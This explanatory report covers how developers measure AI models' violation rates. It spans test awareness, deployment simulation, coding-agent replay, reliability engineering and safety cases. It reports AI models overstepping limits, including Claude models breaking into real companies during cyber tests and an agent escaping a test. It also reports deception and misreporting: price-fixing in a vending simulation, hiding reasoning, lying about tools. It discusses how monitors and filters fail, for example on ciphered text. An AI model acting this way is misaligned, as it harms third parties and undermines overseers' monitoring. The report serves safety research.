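Awareness of being tested has become more common in some tests since then. Apollo found that in 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. The figure was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting and 50.6% for Astra at its highest setting. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

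A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI tested Mythos 5 for sabotage of safety research, it used new methods to make the scenarios more realistic. Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test during the main experiment. But when AISI showed it pairs of real records and artificial copies and asked which was which, Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. The new methods made the model's comments about testing very rare but hardly reduced its ability to spot a test when asked.

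Written reasoning may become a less reliable sign of awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated vending businesses, told Fable 5 that only the most profitable agent would survive. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway. It often justified its conduct by saying that no real person would suffer. A test would then overstate the violation rate in real use, but only if the model can tell real use from a simulation, which models cannot always do. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they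 acted. In the July incident, AISI could not determine to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

### Evidence that awareness may matter little

A model can notice that it is being tested and still refuse for the same reason it would refuse a real user. Fable 5, for example, would not commit insurance fraud in the vending simulation, even under pressure, although it knew the insurer was not real.

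OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour overall, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. If Astra had behaved well only when it noticed a test, the gap should have shrunk. The check can't detect awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning, and it compares the two models without establishing how either would behave in real use.

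A more direct check is to suppress the internal signals associated with awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and see whether the model behaves worse.

For a hard constraint, finding that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test is not very reassuring. Suppose a model breaks the constraint in 1 in 1,000 cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. A developer who suppresses the model's awareness of being tested and repeats the test 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of seeing no violation and wrongly concluding that awareness made no difference.

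## Violation rates measured in real use

Developers can measure how often a model breaks a prohibition in ordinary use by counting violations in real conversations instead of invented scenarios. But this count is available only after the violations have happened, so OpenAI has developed a way to forecast it before a model's release.

### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, gives an unreleased model the openings of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

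1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
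5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

Models rarely identify the replayed conversations as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They registered forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

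### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates over 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some faults are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. A forecaster who knew only which faults were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

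It is harder to predict which faults a new model will make more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

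Three of the six cases in which the difficult prompts were wrong concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts on that topic, so the score did not change, while the violation rate in real use rose 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5 and then rose more than fivefold. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

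The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every fault stays as common as it was with the previous model. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
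| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did better than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the team had registered a different measure, which scores how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecasts were right. On that measure the simulation showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). Common faults count most in the score, and the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled its gains elsewhere. The team had at first mistakenly entered the previous rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was.

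Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a prohibition.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. The prompts then matched real use exactly, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the largest errors remained. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software used to run the model in the simulation and the software in the public service. If the simulated surroundings had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about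 2.5.

### The lowest rate an audit can detect

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. Their automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. The threshold follows from those assumptions:

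expected cases at the threshold = 700,000 × 0.00286% ≈ 20

P(fewer than 10 cases, when 20 are expected) ≈ 0.5%

10 possible kinds × 0.5% = 5%

The audit can therefore rule out a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate above 0.00286%, at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still produce more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies. The assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times has little support so far. The only example is calculator hacking, a fairly common fault that the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1 came out.

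OpenAI estimates that the simulation can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rarer failures with a form of importance sampling on the conversations. They have not yet tried this, and they note that it would not help with a danger that arises only from abilities the older model lacked.

### What the count leaves out

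Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment, self-harm and emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty about the model's own work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. No category is specifically about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Help with such a weapon might fall under "violent wrongdoing", but that category also covers many lesser crimes, and its rate of 15.9 per 100,000 combines them all.

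The category closest to an absolute prohibition is forbidden sexual content involving minors. The grader flagged 12.3 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for this. Some of these may be false alarms, and the figure does not separate grave cases from borderline ones. But the rate in real use for GPT-5 was only 2.4 per 100,000, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole GPT-5.4 figure unless the grader wrongly flags the newer model's replies more often.

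The study also covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, other companies' software that calls the models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The remaining traffic may be a fair sample for measuring harassment or invented facts. But someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to refuse permission or use a temporary chat, so the study probably under-represents the people against whom the prohibition matters most.

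Even within one category, the violation rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates by simulation that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary use would potentially break the company's harassment policy. On difficult prompts, the model gave forbidden replies 17.8% of the time, more than 300 times as often. The estimate leaves out the public model's filters, which should lower the real rate. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. For instance, it believes that removing personal details from conversations can cause the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated.

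### What outsiders can check

Governments and independent researchers cannot access private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Its users received free access between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll compared the forecasts with rates from OpenAI's own traffic, which only the company could do.

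Forecasts based on WildChat were more accurate than the age of its conversations would suggest. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at roughly the real rate when tested on WildChat conversations, even though they predate the fault.

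An outsider could use such forecasts to catch a large misstatement. Suppose a developer says its chatbot invents facts in 10 of every 100,000 replies. If a WildChat test gives a rate of 500 per 100,000, the claim is probably wrong, because 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method's error could easily explain a result of 25 per 100,000.

In six categories that matter most when a model works as an agent, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have calculated this figure differently from their average error of 3.6 for the dishonesty categories, because most of those categories are among the six. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting, which gives an agent little to do.

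Outsiders can also compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had a judge check each reply for any misalignment. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misconduct in artificial conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical. One explanation is that ordinary conversations give some indication of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll consider it equally possible that common faults, such as invented facts, determine much of the Petri score. In that case, ranking well on either measure would be weak evidence that a model keeps an absolute prohibition.

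Their list of categories, unlike the main study's list of 20, included biological risk. But short public chats from 2023 and 2024 probably contain few serious attempts to get help in that area, so even a count of zero would be weak evidence.

### Counting what coding agents do

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, since it might do the damage the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the computer by generating the result of each command. This second model had access to the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

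Realism was measured by showing a judge one real and one simulated run and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The team then replayed about 120,000 programming sessions between OpenAI employees and GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 wrote the new versions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original sessions, but with GPT-5.5 they were higher in most categories. OpenAI's later comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its staff's coding tasks was also a simulation.

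The violation rate per task can be much higher than the rate per command, because one task can involve hundreds of commands. If an agent breaks a rule in one command out of 100,000 and each task takes 300 commands, about 1 task in 330 contains a violation. In its summary for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond the user's intent in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low".

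Live monitoring could provide a far larger sample than any simulation. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, but its announcement gives neither the number of monitored tasks nor the number of flags, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from it.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic has published a count of serious incidents and the number of runs it searched, though these were test runs rather than real use. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

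The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said they had no internet access but set no limits on where to look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

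Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.
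- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, realised later that the target was real, and stopped.

### A broken constraint or a misread situation

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to a failure of the testing setup than of alignment. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. The research model's behaviour supports this reading, because it stopped once it no longer believed it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7's behaviour is the strongest evidence against it. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 went so far to publish the package that its behaviour fell short of ideal, whatever it believed.

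The number of violations depends on how the prohibition defines one:

| What counts as a violation | Runs | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a real organisation's systems | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Continuing after recognising that the system is real | 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 7.3 |
| The same, without the stated excuse that it belongs to the exercise | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 5.1 |
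| Knowingly attacking a target outside the exercise | 0 | 0 | At most 2.1 |

The limits are calculated from Anthropic's figures and treat the runs as independent, although four of the six came from the same exercise. The last row relies on Anthropic's general statement that the models that carried on had assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Someone who thinks Mythos 5 should have trusted its first suspicion could add its run to the second row, bringing that count to five.

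None of these figures is a violation rate for real use. Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection to the internet, and a model without one could not have attacked anybody. If only 1,000 runs had one, the rate in the first row would be 0.6% instead of 0.004%. Anthropic also does not say whether any of the incidents broke one of the hard constraints in Claude's constitution.

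If the models misread their situation, the remedy is mostly to tell them the truth about it and to seal the test environment. More training against hacking would do little for a model that already refuses to attack systems it believes are real. If Opus 4.7 broke a prohibition that it understood, the training failed, and earlier clean tests made the model look more reliable than it was. The three organisations suffered the same intrusion in either case, but a developer who leaves misreadings out of the count will report a lower violation rate.

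Anthropic's instructions misled the models by accident, but an attacker could tell a model the same thing on purpose. If a model keeps a prohibition only while it believes that its actions have real effects, its violation rate depends on how often people persuade it otherwise. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened here. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He wants test networks to refuse every outgoing connection by default, so that containment does not depend on what the model believes.

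## What assurance each architecture can claim

A developer can put a rule layer in front of a system's actions, train the model to refuse, or do both. For the warehouse arm, the strongest claim a rule layer supports is:

The layer blocks all arm movement whenever its input indicates that a person is in the danger zone, regardless of the other predicate values.

This assumes that the checked model matches the running code, that the verifier has no bug that hides a fault, and that no command reaches the motors without passing through the layer. To make a claim about people, engineers must also assume that the sensor detects everyone. If the sensor misses 1 person in 1,000, the claim becomes statistical.

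For a trained model that has completed 3 million tests without a violation, the strongest claim is:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the model breaks the constraint in at most 1 in a million responses to prompts like those in the test.

This assumes that the testers drew prompts independently from the population that users will send, that the judge caught every violation, that nobody changes the model afterwards, and that the model behaves the same when a prompt looks like a test. For a single prompt, BEAVER can replace the statistics with a proof, given a fixed judge and a limit on length.

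What we can claim about the rule layer holds for every input, including any an attacker chooses, but it is only about the symbols the layer processes, not the responses themselves. We can make claims about the trained model's responses, but these hold only on average.

### Failure rates in aviation and industry

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains where aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems that can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways. If each of these 100 possible failures occurs once in a billion hours, the fleet can expect about one catastrophe in its lifetime.

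IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. It sets one scale for systems that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that work continuously:

| Level | Probability of failure each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
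| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. Engineers call each occasion on which a safety system has to act a demand, and

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand.

For a chatbot's prohibition, a demand is a request that the model ought to refuse. Suppose a service gives a billion responses a day and one request in a million is for something forbidden. That makes 1,000 demands a day. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, it violates the prohibition about every ten days. A reactor's shutdown system with the same probability of failure and one demand a year would fail about once in 10,000 years. To keep the service below one violation in a billion hours, the model could fail on no more than about 2 in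 100 billion forbidden requests.

That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the aviation limit counts catastrophes, and bad advice about a weapon leads to a catastrophe only if someone acts on it and succeeds. The chance of that is hard to estimate. The comparison is too lenient in another respect, because an attacker can choose requests to make the model fail and send as many as the service allows, whereas the weather a flight computer encounters isn't chosen to make it fail.

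Britain's limit on claims for nuclear software is not unusual. According to Littlewood and Rushby, UK assessors commonly reject claims that a system of any kind has a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose that a model violates its constraint in 1 response in 10,000 and that a filter, which reads every response, misses 1% of violations. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. This is correct only if the filter misses 1% of the violations that this particular model produces:

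P(violation reaches the user) = P(model violates) × P(filter misses | model violates)

If the filter misses half of them, the result is 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times as high.

Training can make the model's violations overlap with the filter's misses. Suppose the developer tests the filter on 1,000 harmful texts, 990 in plain language and ten in a cipher. The filter misses only the ten in cipher, so its miss rate is 1%. But if the model has learned to refuse every plain-language request and breaks its constraint only in cipher, the filter misses every violation and adds no protection.

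The developer could measure the overlap by running the filter on the model's own violations. As with a judge, the filter would have to catch 300 out of 300 to support a miss rate below 1%. A model that violates its constraint once in 10,000 responses needs about 3 million responses to produce 300 violations. The developer could also use those responses to test the model and filter together. If no violation got through, the test would directly support a combined failure rate below one in a million. A less safe variant of the model would need fewer responses to produce 300 violations, but its violations might be easier to catch.

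If the developer knows nothing about the overlap, it can safely claim only that violations get past the filter at no more than the model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which assessors may multiply probabilities. The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the plant's requirement allowed it one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

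They call a channel (one of the two systems) "perfect" if it would never fail in the way that matters, however long it ran. Let p(A) be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let p(B) be the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect, which means that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. The pair therefore fails only when A fails and B is imperfect.
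2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Once p(A) is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(pair fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

The third step doesn't work for two channels that each fail occasionally, because they tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same demands. In the example of the filter that misses half the model's violations, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, so nearly all of the risk comes from the covariance, which assessors usually can't estimate.

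One mistake could still undermine both p(A) and p(B). If the developers misunderstood what the system had to do, they may have built the misunderstanding into both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both:

P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p(A) × p(B)

They consider 10⁻⁵ plausible for C, 10⁻³ for p(A) and 10⁻² for p(B), which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels cannot lower the bound below C. If p(A) and p(B) were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

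Another approach, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, multiplies the two bounds on failure probability and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p(B) is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This avoids C, but the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

The two channels also need different kinds of evidence. Assessors can estimate p(A) down to about 10⁻⁴ by random testing if the tests match real operation and the judge is reliable. For p(B), they need a very simple design, a proof, or preferably both. A single failure of B in testing disproves the claim that it is perfect, and the developers must then replace the whole channel.

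### Why a learned filter does not qualify

A classifier that misses 1% of violations is certainly imperfect, so its p(B) is 1. The bound becomes p(A) × 1, the same as for the model alone, even though the classifier may well stop most violations.

Even if a test found no mistakes, the classifier would not be a candidate for perfection either. In 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instruments. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from case to case, so assessors must measure how reliable the match is and can't claim it is perfect. A classifier's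 verdict that a page of chemistry would help someone build a weapon is a property of this kind.

(The incident also shows the cost of a false alarm. A chatbot that wrongly blocks a response usually loses only one answer, so its developer can afford a much more sensitive filter than an aircraft designer can.)

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relaxed the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference. For a filter that reads a billion responses a day, even one miss in a billion could matter, and a classifier's developer would struggle to show a rate that low.

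A rule layer can qualify if it reads its predicate directly from the proposed action. An example is a layer that blocks every network connection to an address outside an approved list. Suppose that an agent attempts a forbidden connection in 1 task in 100, and that assessors put the probability of any flaw in the layer at 1 in 1,000. The strongest claim for the two together is then:

> The probability that the agent makes a forbidden connection in a random task is at most 1 in 100,000, plus the probability of a fault common to both safeguards.

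A single fault can weaken more than one safeguard. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one misunderstanding removed the barrier and gave the models a reason to believe that their targets were simulated.

No such layer exists for the prohibition on helping with biological weapons. Adding a learned filter to the model does not change the form of the strongest claim a developer can make. The developer has to test the model and filter as one system, and every assumption about prompts, judges and test awareness still applies.

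### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think sampling can never be enough for the most powerful systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that building AI to provably satisfy set requirements is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. This would not necessarily involve proving anything about the neural network, because even an inscrutable system could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

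This idea is appealing because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be a small program, which makes it a good candidate for Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel. Even if the system that writes the proofs were dishonest and far more intelligent than its overseers, it could not get an invalid proof past a correct checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee needs:

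- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, so the proposal is compatible with a model that can in principle write any text.

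Critics object mainly to the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson says, a prover would need more accurate models and data about the starting conditions than anyone could realistically obtain. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have known about for decades.

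The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe needs only the detail that the specification calls for, and where possible it should overestimate what could go wrong. For a robot arm behind a fence, the model could assume that people outside the fence might move in any way. If the arm can't reach past the fence and nobody can get through it, the proof holds without any prediction of what people will do.

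The same approach is much less useful for biology. A cautious model would have to treat any answer that might contribute to a weapon as dangerous, which could include much of an ordinary microbiology course. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can find a model that errs on the safe side and still lets the system do useful work. The fence shows that this is possible for some physical dangers, but nobody has shown that it is possible for knowledge.

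Proofs supplied by the AI system have a related weakness. The checker shows only that a plan is safe if the world model is right. A very capable system that searches through many plans might find one that satisfies the written specification only because the world model leaves something out. The plan would still cause harm even though its proof was valid.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and wants the field to pursue a range of approaches, but that many papers substantially overclaim.

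Working systems are still far from what the advocates have in mind. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and his team proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted code, so it applies to the network only if the two always agree. Runtime verification tools are more practical. They can generate a monitor from a formal requirement and guarantee that it raises an alarm as soon as the requirement is broken, but someone has to write the requirement formally first.

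Tegmark also argues that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But drug regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, which produce statistical estimates from a sample of patients, so his comparison supports requiring a statistical estimate more than it supports requiring a proof.

### Safety cases

Proofs, test results and engineering judgement can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries have used it since. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

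*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. Published safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, whose safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development rather than from not crashing in tests. They also found a published argument that cites evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" without explaining why the evidence establishes it.

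Their criticism describes the method fairly, but it is harder to act on for a trained constraint. An aircraft designer can explain why a thicker wing spar carries more load. A developer can record which data it removed and which behaviour it rewarded, but can't yet calculate the resulting violation rate from those choices. Assurance therefore has to depend more on testing than it does in aviation.

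A decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of a case which argues that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Treating them as independent, the researchers found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component:

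0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same answer, 4.9%. If confidence in each component were only 95%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim might raise overall confidence, although a shared mistake could undermine those arguments too.

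The remaining doubt matters more than the number in the claim. Suppose that a developer claims a violation rate of one in a billion and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the rate might be 1 in 1,000. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 20,000. Making the claim ten times stricter would leave this figure almost unchanged, while halving the doubt would halve it.

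Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish. They tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities, which makes the procedure easier to repeat, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong. They considered the search for weak points in the argument valuable in its own right.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation during training, before a model is released. Developers should have to produce it before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a written safety argument. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north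 star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

The argument must cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the test environment contains the model, and how monitors detect problems. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

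The dissent report and the veto address the doubts that Barrett and colleagues tried to measure, since people who build a system tend to overlook its weak points. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI also proposes to give auditors enough access to check the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models by staff or the public. A safety case that met the guidelines would not by itself support a claim about how often a released model breaks a prohibition.

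By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It tests that containment by having its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. This is a good way to find flaws, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

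The layers may also depend on each other. Monitors work best when a model writes down what it intends to do, and OpenAI treats a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that cheats without saying so. If training taught a model to misbehave without mentioning it, alignment and monitoring could fail together, as the model and filter both do on enciphered text.

OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This Greek report covers a later proposal by the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They suggest that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The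 proposal does not settle who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.
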